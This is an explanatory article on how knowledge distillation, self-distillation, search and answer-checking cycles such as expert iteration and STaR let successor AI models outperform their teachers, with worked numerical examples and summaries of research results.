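# How distillation lets successor AI systems advance beyond their teachers

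## What does a teacher model pass on to its successor?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to replace models that were too large to run with smaller, cheaper copies. Developers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also use it to build successors, which learn from an earlier model and are meant to surpass it. How far a successor can advance depends first on what the teacher passes on, which for language models is mostly probabilities over words.

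A language model takes in text and assigns each token in its fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words or fragments of words. The network first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. To write an answer, the system draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

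In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a developer runs the model over a huge body of text. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the training program adjusts the network's weights (its billions of internal numbers) to reduce that loss. Researchers call this training target one-hot because it assigns 1 to the token that occurred and 0 to all others, including those that would have fit just as well. Distillation replaces or supplements this target.

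### From compressed ensembles to borrowed text

Distillation is older than language models. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted the accuracy of large ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models, on devices as limited as hearing aids. *KDFP* (2026) describes their technique as generating synthetic data from the teacher ensemble and training a small model on it.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the method and changed the student's training targets to the teacher's whole set of probabilities, called soft targets. The probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers also carry information. It may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. When the teacher is confident, much of this information lies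 in very small probabilities. One handwritten 2 might get a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, while another 2 gets the reverse. They therefore divided the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, which flattens the distribution and gives these small probabilities more influence on the student's training.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one made 146 after ordinary training. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, or 87%, having learned what a 3 looks like only from the teacher's probabilities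 for images of other digits. Correcting one number, the network's built-in tendency to answer "3", raised the share to 98.6%. The researchers chose that correction using test results, however, so the 87% figure is more reliable.

Hinton and colleagues found a similar result in speech recognition. Ten networks each classified about 58.9% of audio frames correctly, and their averaged predictions reached 61.1%. A single network of the same size, distilled from the ten, reached 60.8%. *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, reports that with only 3% of the speech data, a network trained with soft targets reached 57.0%, while one trained without them peaked at 44.5%.

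The word "distillation" has since taken on a looser meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, gives the everyday meaning as training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, and prefers the term "synthetic data". A developer sends prompts to a model, collects its responses and trains another model to predict them. This is closer to the 2006 procedure than to the 2015 one because it doesn't use soft targets.

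### One token, two targets

Hinton and colleagues got their best results by training on the teacher's probabilities and the correct answers together. For language models, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the combination as a mixed loss:

loss = (1 − α) × data loss + α × KL(teacher ‖ student)

The data loss is the ordinary next-token loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. It is the sum, over all tokens in the vocabulary, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. It is zero when the two distributions match. α ranges from 0 (ordinary pretraining) to 1 (pure imitation of the teacher).

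Suppose the training text reads "She poured the tea into a" and the next word is "cup". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the vocabulary has only three words.

| Next token | Student now | One-hot target | Teacher's soft target | Blend at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 60% | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| mug | 5% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| bowl | 35% | 0% | 10% | 5% |

A training step moves each token's logit in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. The one-hot target raises "cup" and lowers the other two words, while the teacher's target raises both "cup" and "mug". The corpus happened to contain "cup", but the soft target adds the information that "mug" would also have been a sensible continuation and that the student gave it too little probability. The data loss here is −ln 0.60, about 0.51, the KL term is about 0.26, and the mixed loss at α = 0.5 is about 0.39.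 Minimising the mixed loss is the same as training on the blended column.

The student could learn the same thing from an unlimited corpus, because other writers would describe pouring tea into mugs. But the exact same context rarely appears twice in real text, and the teacher has already combined the evidence from many similar sentences. The teacher's 70/20/10 split may be wrong, so training also includes the data loss, which pulls the student back toward real text.

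Researchers have not settled how much weight each part should get. Lu and Liu tried several values of α for each teacher and found that weak teachers generally worked best at low values and strong ones at higher values. Pure imitation was usually worse than a mixture. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found pure imitation statistically similar to the best mixture. The two groups used different training data and teachers, so a developer probably has to search for the right value. Beyond some point, a stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap.

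### What each form of transfer requires

Soft targets give the student the most information per token, but the student's developer needs the teacher's probabilities across the vocabulary at every position of the training text. Researchers call this white-box access. Developers have it for their own models and for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The teacher and student usually also need the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one model splits "teapot" in two and the other keeps it whole, their probabilities do not line up. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes recent work on getting round this mismatch.

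Customers of a closed model usually do not have access to its full token probabilities, which can serve as soft targets for a student. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide tells programmers to remove requests for log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) whenever the model's reasoning is switched on. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning cannot be switched off, so it supplies no soft targets. Some smaller GPT-6 models allow reasoning to be switched off.

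Written answers are much easier to obtain. A developer needs only a set of prompts and the text the teacher returns for them. *SODA* (2026) calls this the black-box setting. In the standard method, sequence-level distillation, the developer treats the teacher's answer as the correct text and trains the student to predict it token by token. This is also off-policy distillation, because the student did not write the text.

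In principle, a student can learn the same thing from the teacher's text as from its soft targets. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that sampled sequences give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. If the teacher completed the tea sentence a thousand times, about 700 completions would begin with "cup". But each sample shows only one of the words that could come next, and the developer pays for every sample.

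More is lost when the text is incomplete. Current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a student trained on that reasoning has far more to imitate than one trained only on the answers. Several companies now withhold the reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to read the full reasoning of the open-weight gpt-oss models and notes that the company's hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

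Another weakness of teacher-written text is that the student practises only in situations that the teacher's writing reaches. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose strong moves come in positions that a novice will rarely meet. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token. In the tea example, "bowl" would score ln(0.10/0.35), or −1.25, and "mug" would score ln(0.20/0.05), or +1.39. Training then uses these scores much like the rewards in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts.

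The teacher's scores can show where a mistake began. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, because it was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

For this method, the teacher has to process text it did not write and return one probability per token. An interface that reports probabilities only for the model's own output is not enough. Developers who have both models can get these probabilities directly, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) lists technical reports on the Qwen, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek models that describe the method. A developer who has only the teacher's text can only approximate it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation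 for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes two substitutes: write a grading rubric from the differences between the teacher's and the student's answers, or train a separate network to tell them apart and reward the student when that network rates its answers well. Both judge the answer as a whole, so they lose the token-by-token detail.

The last thing a predecessor can pass on is its weights. Reusing weights is not strictly distillation, since the successor doesn't learn from the predecessor's outputs, but the two are easy to combine. Hinton and colleagues combined them in image classifiers. They started each specialist network from the weights of a generalist, so that it did not have to relearn basic visual features, and then trained it further on a small group of easily confused classes. A successor that starts this way inherits everything the earlier model can do, including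 abilities that no prompt in a distillation set would have drawn out. It also inherits the architecture, unless its developer finds a way to convert the weights. Anyone who has the weights can produce the other three kinds of material at will, which makes open-weight models convenient teachers.

### What counts as going beyond the teacher

In the plainest sense, a student advances beyond its teacher by scoring higher at the same task. In some of Busbridge and colleagues' runs, students predicted held-out web text better than the teachers whose probabilities they had learned from. Interconnects gives a commercial example, the period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and credits much of that lead to good internal distillation from Opus checkpoints (saved versions of a model). This is an outsider's explanation, and the essay gives no measurements for it.

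Papers often report a different quantity, the gain over the same student trained without a teacher. For their 1.7-billion-parameter student, the largest relative gain Lu and Liu report on downstream benchmarks (tests of knowledge and reasoning) is 4.3%, from a teacher of the same size trained on six times as much data. The student scored 40.1% without a teacher, so the gain takes it to roughly 42%, still below the teacher's 43.2%.

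A successor can also surpass its teacher on only some tasks. In another of Lu and Liu's runs, the teacher had the same size and amount of training data as the student and differed only in its random seed. Distillation improved the student's fit to text like its training data by 1.0%, its fit to other kinds of text by 3.5% and its benchmark accuracy by 1.5%. The 1.0% gain is about as large as the difference between two ordinary runs with different seeds, so the student and teacher are roughly equal on familiar text, and only the 3.5% gain looks like a clear improvement over the teacher. Similarly, a student taught by several specialists does not automatically keep all their strengths, as Song and Zheng note. It may therefore have the best average score but still perform worse than each teacher in that teacher's own field.

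A successor may also advance beyond its teacher in a third sense, by being a better starting point for further training. Song and Zheng treat accuracy and readiness for further learning as separate outcomes, and a hypothetical example shows how a model can be less accurate but readier to learn. On a set of 100 problems, model A solves 60 on every attempt and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem on half its attempts. With one attempt per problem, A scores 60% and B scores 50%. With eight attempts per problem, B solves more than 99% and A still solves 60%. RL trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, so B would have successes to learn from on all 100 problems, while A would have none on the 40 it never solves.

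Thinking Machines used distillation in this preparatory way. It first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on teacher-written solutions to 400,000 prompts, which brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. It then trained that student with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own work, and reached 70% in about 150 steps. Such scoring is of little use until the student tends to produce tokens to which the teacher also assigns a reasonable probability, and training on the written solutions had made such tokens more likely.

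All of these comparisons can mislead if the two models run under different conditions. Sampling temperature, the number of attempts and thinking time all affect the score. OpenAI lets users set a model's reasoning effort, up to "max", and states that higher effort gives better answers. If a student at high effort beats its teacher at low effort, the student may have learned nothing that the teacher lacks. A fair test therefore gives both models the same sampling settings and the same thinking time, preferably counted in tokens, because "high" may not mean the same amount of thinking in both models. This is only partly possible with a closed teacher. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not accept a temperature setting.

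## How can imitation alone produce a better model?

Students trained only to imitate a teacher sometimes outperform it, without search, rewards or a verifier (a program or model that checks whether an answer is right). A perfect copy would have the teacher's abilities and all of its mistakes. The simplest way for a student to do better is for the teacher's mistakes to cancel out.

### Averaging out one teacher's errors

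Suppose a teacher answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A student that trains on many of these answers learns the same percentages. It is also right 40% of the time if it samples its answers from them, but it is always right if it gives the most likely answer every time. Lowering the sampling temperature moves the student from the first case towards the second, because sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the student is right 73% of the time, and at T = 0.25 it is right 98% of the time.

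Now suppose that one of the wrong answers has 45%, while the right one still has 40%. Choosing the most likely answer is then wrong every time, and the student would do better to answer at random. Averaging removes scattered errors but preserves consistent ones, however many samples the student sees, so correcting consistent errors takes more than imitation. In *Can Students Beyond the Teacher?*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary distillation passes on a teacher's wrong knowledge as well as its right knowledge. By filtering out and correcting the teacher's errors, they trained students that outperformed it.

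The teacher in the 40% example would also be right every time if it always gave its most likely answer, so the example doesn't require a student. For long answers, choosing the most likely next token may not lead to the most common conclusion, but a developer can sample many complete answers and take the majority. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which this kind of voting raised a model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points without any additional training. A student trained on the majority answers might reach that accuracy in one attempt instead of many, which would make it cheaper to run, but it could do nothing that the teacher couldn't already do with voting.

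Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) at Apple showed in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* that a model could improve by imitating its own output. They had the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, at an altered temperature and with the least likely tokens cut off. They then trained the same model on these solutions without checking whether they worked. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Changing the original model's temperature, with no training, gave scores between 41.3% and 43.5%.

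They explain the improvement by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some positions, only one token is right and any other breaks the program. At others, such as the start of a function, several tokens could each begin a workable solution. A low temperature reduces errors at the first kind but narrows the choice at the second, while a high temperature widens the choice but lets in more errors. Training on the trimmed samples removed unlikely tokens where only one was right and kept the alternatives where there were several, which no single temperature could do for the original model. In another run, the researchers sampled at such a high temperature that about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. The model still improved, to 48.1%, so correct programs were probably not the main source of the gain.

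Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points. The comparison covered only sampling settings that stay fixed throughout an answer, so a sampler that changed its temperature from token to token might recover some of the difference without training. The researchers describe the gain as ability the model already had but ordinary sampling did not bring out.

### Chess players and the model that imitated them

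The objection is weaker when the teachers are people. A chess player cannot face the same position a thousand times and then choose the move that came up most often, but a model trained on thousands of players can do something close to that. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word for cases where a model outperforms every expert who produced its training data. The researchers trained small, 50-million-parameter language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data included moves and results, but no ratings or rules.

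Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most likely move, the 1000 and 1300 models reached ratings of around 1500 (the paper also gives a figure of about 1450 for the 1000 model). The 1500 model did not surpass the players it had learned from.

If a model imitates its experts perfectly and samples at the ordinary temperature of 1, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it can't be higher than the best expert's. But if the model would beat the best expert by always choosing its most likely move, it will also do so at every temperature below some threshold. The proofs of both results assume unlimited data, a perfect fit and experts who are all equally likely to have supplied the move in any position.

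The low temperature helped most in a small number of positions. It raised Stockfish's estimate of the 1000 model's chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. We would expect this if weak players usually play sensibly but occasionally blunder, each in different positions.

To explain the failure at 1500, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. In common positions, players in the 1500 dataset chose less varied moves than those in the other two datasets. That fits the 45% example, in which the remaining errors are shared. But this compares only three datasets, and the limits of a small network that plays without seeing the board could also explain the result.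 The researchers add that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Selecting and combining what different experts know

Averaging is only one route. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. To test these, the researchers built a large network of facts about fictional people and places and gave each simulated expert an incomplete or partly wrong copy. They then trained language models on paragraphs that the experts generated from their copies.

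Skill denoising is the averaging already described. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the student answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature, but stayed close to 20% at a temperature of 1. An answer given by a fifth of the experts can still be the most common by a wide margin if the other experts' answers are spread across many alternatives.

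Skill selection works when experts have different fields and write mostly about their own. Suppose two experts are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, so that each averages 60% on a test covering both equally. If each expert wrote 80% of the text about their own field, a perfect imitator would be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, even at ordinary temperature. If both wrote equally about everything, the imitator would average 60%, as the chess theorem requires. In the simulation, experts who had only 1% or 10% of the facts right produced a nearly perfect student, given enough experts who kept to their fields. A developer with several teachers can create this specialization deliberately, for example by using one to teach mathematics and another to teach translation.

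Skill generalization is the most ambitious of the three, because no expert has the answer. For example, one expert may know which town a singer was born in and another may know the name of that town's mayor, but neither knows who is mayor of the singer's birthplace. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on single facts, plus 80,000 two-step facts that each fell within one expert's field. On two-step questions that crossed fields, the model scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple word-association shortcuts. Rewording the single facts in varied ways raised the model's score to 37%.

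When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it scored over 60%. The researchers point out that this turns the problem back into skill selection, since some expert has supplied each step. So the student produced answers that none of its sources had, but it did so much more reliably when it could assemble them from pieces the sources had.

### Teachers that make different mistakes

A developer with several teachers can also average their answers. Suppose three teachers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such teachers, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. If the teachers all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time no matter how many there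 are.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N voters as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where p is each voter's accuracy and ρ the average correlation between voters. As N grows, the variance falls towards p(1 − p)ρ and not towards zero. When ρ is 0.5, a hundred voters cancel out about as much random error as two independent ones.

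A single student can gain from such averaging. The speech network that Hinton and colleagues distilled from ten others, for example, was more accurate than the typical network among the ten. Tastet and Timiryasov (2024), in *BabyLlama-2*, tried the same with language models. They trained two 345-million-parameter teachers on 9.5 million words, then trained a student of the same size on the same text and the teachers' averaged outputs. The student averaged 64.0% across a set of language tests, against 61.3% and 63.6% for its teachers. A second run gave 64.2% against 62.9% and 63.1%. A search over 265 other training runs found no settings that reliably closed the gap. A third teacher added little, and the experiment doesn't show whether the gain survives with normal amounts of data.

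Those teachers differed only in their random starting weights. Models from different companies differ in more ways, but their errors still overlap a great deal. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so a developer who uses several strong teachers can rely less on their mistakes being independent.

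*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in rough numerical estimates. One model's repeated estimates scattered independently around its own average, so averaging more samples removed the scatter. But the averages of different models tended to miss in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.83 (about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme questions).

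In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, no doubt partly because weaker models also had votes. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but picking out the right answer would have required some way to check the answers. Even a perfect choice among models fails on questions that all of them get wrong, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found such questions in open-ended mathematics and programming across 67 leading models.

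Choosing teachers for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups' majority votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right ones on nine, though mostly by about one question in a hundred. Training the teachers on different data may also help. In experiments on small models, *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found signs that voting works best when each model has trained on its own examples.

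### Students identical to their teachers

A student can sometimes beat a single teacher of the same size and design after training on the same data. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier in the usual way, then trained an identical network, starting from new random weights, to match the first one's output probabilities. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. For their smallest DenseNet (a type of image network), the teacher's error was 18.25% and the student's was 16.95%. They trained two such students for each of four DenseNets, and all eight beat their teachers.

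The effect has limits. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, three of the eight students did worse than their teachers. Repeating the process, with each student teaching the next, brought uneven gains that stopped after a few generations. Small language models improved only when the training also included the real text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) has since used same-size distillation to pretrain larger language models.

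When the network and the data stay the same, one explanation for the improvement is that the teacher's probabilities act as regularization, which is anything in training that discourages a model from fitting its examples too closely. A one-hot target pushes the network towards complete certainty about every picture, including ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Label smoothing, an older remedy, moves a fixed share of the probability to the other classes. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) argues that a teacher also does this, but varies the amount for each example, and that later generations improve because their teachers' predictions become less certain and more varied. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) describes a related benefit, which is that the teacher weakens the influence of wrong labels. This is error averaging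 again, applied to the training labels. If one picture of a fox is labelled "dog", a teacher that has learned from many correctly labelled foxes may still give "fox" a substantial probability.

The other account treats self-distillation as a hidden ensemble. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) analyzes data in which several features each identify a class, as ears or whiskers might identify a cat. A network that happens to learn the ears first can classify most of its training pictures, which leaves little training signal for learning the whiskers. A student with different starting weights may learn the whiskers on its own, and training on the teacher's probabilities also pushes it to learn the ears, so it ends up with both. The paper proves that this improves accuracy on data with this kind of structure.

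An experiment by Furlanello and colleagues suggests that both accounts are partly right. They kept the teacher's highest probability for each picture and shuffled the rest among the other classes, destroying the information about which classes resemble each other. Students trained on these shuffled targets still beat all four teachers, as the regularization account predicts. But their gain was only between a quarter and three-fifths of the gain from unshuffled targets, so the information lost in shuffling mattered too.

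Close copying doesn't seem to explain why students improve. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) cites earlier findings that students often agree with their teachers less than expected, and that closer agreement does not reliably make them better. Born-again students are also no substitute for independent models. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that an ensemble of successive generations did worse than an ensemble of networks trained separately from scratch, presumably because each generation had inherited its predecessor's tendencies.

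In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) doubt that distillation leads to better final models. For a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression, they prove that training on a teacher's predictions and training on the true labels end at the same solution. The teacher's predictions only remove the random variation in the labels, so the student reaches that solution with less noise. If training stops early, the student could therefore look better only because it is closer to the solution. The proofs cover simple models, though, and deep networks can reach many different solutions that fit the same data. The born-again gains on CIFAR-100 look real, but they come from many passes over a small dataset, and it would be a mistake to expect gains of that size where fresh data are plentiful.

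### When the gains outweigh the losses

Most students that surpass their teachers do so on some questions and do worse on others. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into a student-favored subdomain, where the student's error is no larger than the teacher's, and a teacher-favored subdomain, where it is larger. The student does better overall if its advantage on the first outweighs its deficit on the second. This condition is little more than arithmetic, but it helps in deciding where a student should imitate its teacher.

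The researchers first trained the teacher and the student separately on the task's correct answers, and compared their losses on each example. The weight on imitating the teacher was then

weight = student's loss / (student's loss + teacher's loss)

with the remaining weight on the correct answer. If the student's loss is 3 and the teacher's is 1, imitation gets 75% of the weight. If the losses are the other way round, it gets 25%, which protects what the student already does better. Because the method uses correct answers throughout, it is not pure imitation.

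A 3-billion-parameter student most clearly outperformed its 8-billion-parameter teacher at picking out medical terms in Japanese text, scoring 0.711 to the teacher's 0.667. Summed over the individual test examples, the student's advantages came to 33.3 and the teacher's to 20.4. The student stayed behind on medical question answering, where the teacher had the lower loss on most examples. Across all six tasks, the student averaged 0.763, far above the 0.655 it reached without a teacher but slightly below the teacher's 0.773, even though the researchers used the student's best checkpoint for each task.

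## What do search and answer checking add, and can the cycle be repeated?

Imitation passes on any mistake that the teacher makes consistently. A developer can do better by improving the teacher's answers before the student learns from them. The method has four steps:

1. Give the teacher more computing time per problem than it normally gets, so that it can look ahead or make many attempts.
2. Keep the best results, using a search program or a verifier to select them.
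3. Train the successor to produce those results directly, in one attempt.
4. Make the successor the teacher and start again.

Researchers often call the first two steps amplification and the third distillation. If all goes well, the successor can do in one attempt what its predecessor needed a long search to do. The next search starts from a better model and may find results that the earlier search could not.

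### The cycle in board games

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named this method expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The teacher was Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses each move by simulating many continuations of the game (here 10,000) and concentrating on the more promising ones. The student was a neural network that chose moves without looking ahead.

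The researchers first trained a network to imitate a plain search program. The network won 87 of 162 games against that program, roughly matching its teacher. They then used the network's move probabilities to steer the search towards plausible moves. The guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games, although consulting the network halved its speed. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original. The researchers also repeated the two steps, starting from no knowledge of good play, and produced a program that defeated MoHex 1.0, a former champion.

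Soft targets helped here too. One network learned only which move the search chose, while another learned what share of the search's simulations went to each move. They were about equally good at predicting the search's choice, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. (On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.) Its targets showed which moves were nearly as good as the best, so its mistakes were probably less serious.

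DeepMind used a similar cycle to train AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search used both to run 1,600 simulations per move. Training then moved the network's probabilities towards those produced by the search and its estimate towards the actual winner, and the updated network guided the next games. After three days, the program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0.

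DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games, and rated it against earlier versions.

| Program | Looks ahead? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

Without search, the network came within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 and ran on 176 graphics processors. Training had turned much of what the searches found into immediate judgement. But the network was 2,130 points stronger with search, so most of the program's final advantage still came from searching during play.

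The cycle also worked better than imitating people. Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design on the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. Go suits this method unusually well because a program can apply the rules to determine the winner of every game with almost no computation.

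### Many attempts and an answer key

For language models, developers usually use repeated sampling instead of tree search. In rejection sampling, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and the developer keeps those whose final answers are correct. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. A successor that learned to give the successful answer first would solve 97% of such problems on its first attempt, up from 20%.

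Harder problems are much less likely to enter the training set. If the teacher solves a problem 1% of the time, it has only a 15% chance of finding a solution in 16 attempts, and it needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. Repeating the cycle helps because practice on easier problems may raise the successor's success rate on the harder one from 1% to 20%, which would give it a more than 95% chance of finding a solution in 16 attempts.

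In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the cycle to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. They had many questions with known answers but almost no worked solutions. They showed the model about ten worked examples, asked it to reason through each question, and kept the reasoning that led to right answers. For the questions it got wrong, they revealed the answer and asked for reasoning that reached it, then removed the hint before adding the reasoning to the training set. They trained the original GPT-J on the whole collection, used the resulting model to write the next collection, and repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

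On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. GPT-J reached 60.0% when trained on the answers alone, and GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, reached 73.0%. On addition, the model solved less than 1% of two-digit sums at the start and 32% after one round. Without hints, it generally mastered sums of one length before the next. In a further run with longer sums, it solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had never trained on any that long.

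The cycle stalled on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 3.1% to only 10.7%, and the final training set covered just 28.7% of the available problems. The model got no training signal from problems it never solved, and revealing their answers hardly helped. The older GPT-2 was too weak to start the cycle even on arithmetic. Later models can solve far more problems from the start. *LightReasoner* (2025) gave several base models one attempt at each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, and each model solved between 4,000 and 7,000.

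Checking answers against a key also doesn't test the reasoning. On a question with five choices, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and the filter keeps the reasoning that came with it even if it is faulty. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature made this more common, and in arithmetic the written working eventually became meaningless. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that this kind of training also often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

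### What happens when the verifier is wrong

Suppose 20% of a teacher's answers are right, 10% are wrong in a way that the verifier always accepts, and the verifier rejects the other 70%. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are then right, so a student that learns to reproduce them improves from 20% to 67% in one round. Further rounds bring no improvement, because the verifier accepts everything the student writes and the accepted set stays two-thirds right.

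Random errors do much less damage. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts all the right answers and a random tenth of the wrong ones. The odds of a right answer then follow a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

Here, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 10, from 1:4 to 2.5:1, 25:1 and 250:1. Accuracy rises from 20% to 71%, 96% and 99.6%. A verifier that makes frequent but random mistakes can therefore be better than one with a single consistent blind spot if the developer plans many rounds.

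Both examples assume that the student reproduces the accepted answers in the same proportions. Real training could go worse than the first example if the wrong answers that pass the check are easier to produce than the right ones, because the student may then learn the wrong ones faster.

### Questions that nobody can check directly

Many useful tasks have neither a winner nor an answer key. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) that the cycle could still work if many calls to a model replaced tree search. The model could, for example, split a question into parts and answer each one, and developers could then train it to give the combined answer directly.

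Christiano's motive was safety. RL needs a reward that captures what people want, and it is unclear how to get one for complicated goals. If a model's aims start close to what people want, and thinking for longer doesn't change them, then repeated rounds might make the model more capable while keeping it aligned. Christiano did not expect tree search itself to keep a model aligned if it were used to pursue a simple goal in the real world.

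In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, puts these to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer. Another network learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the person does not have to take part every time. OpenAI, where they did the research, explained that expert iteration reinforces a training signal that already exists, while iterated amplification builds one up.

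The researchers tested it on five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. A question about 64 shuffles can become two questions about 32, then four about 16, and so on. The models learned all five tasks, at worst modestly slower than models trained on the correct answers. They needed about twice as much computation per question as those models, but only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions instead of tens of millions of correct answers.

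No people took part, however. A hand-written program split the questions, and every question had an exact answer. The results show that the training process can be stable when the splitting is sound, but not whether people could split up a question such as how to design a city's transport system.

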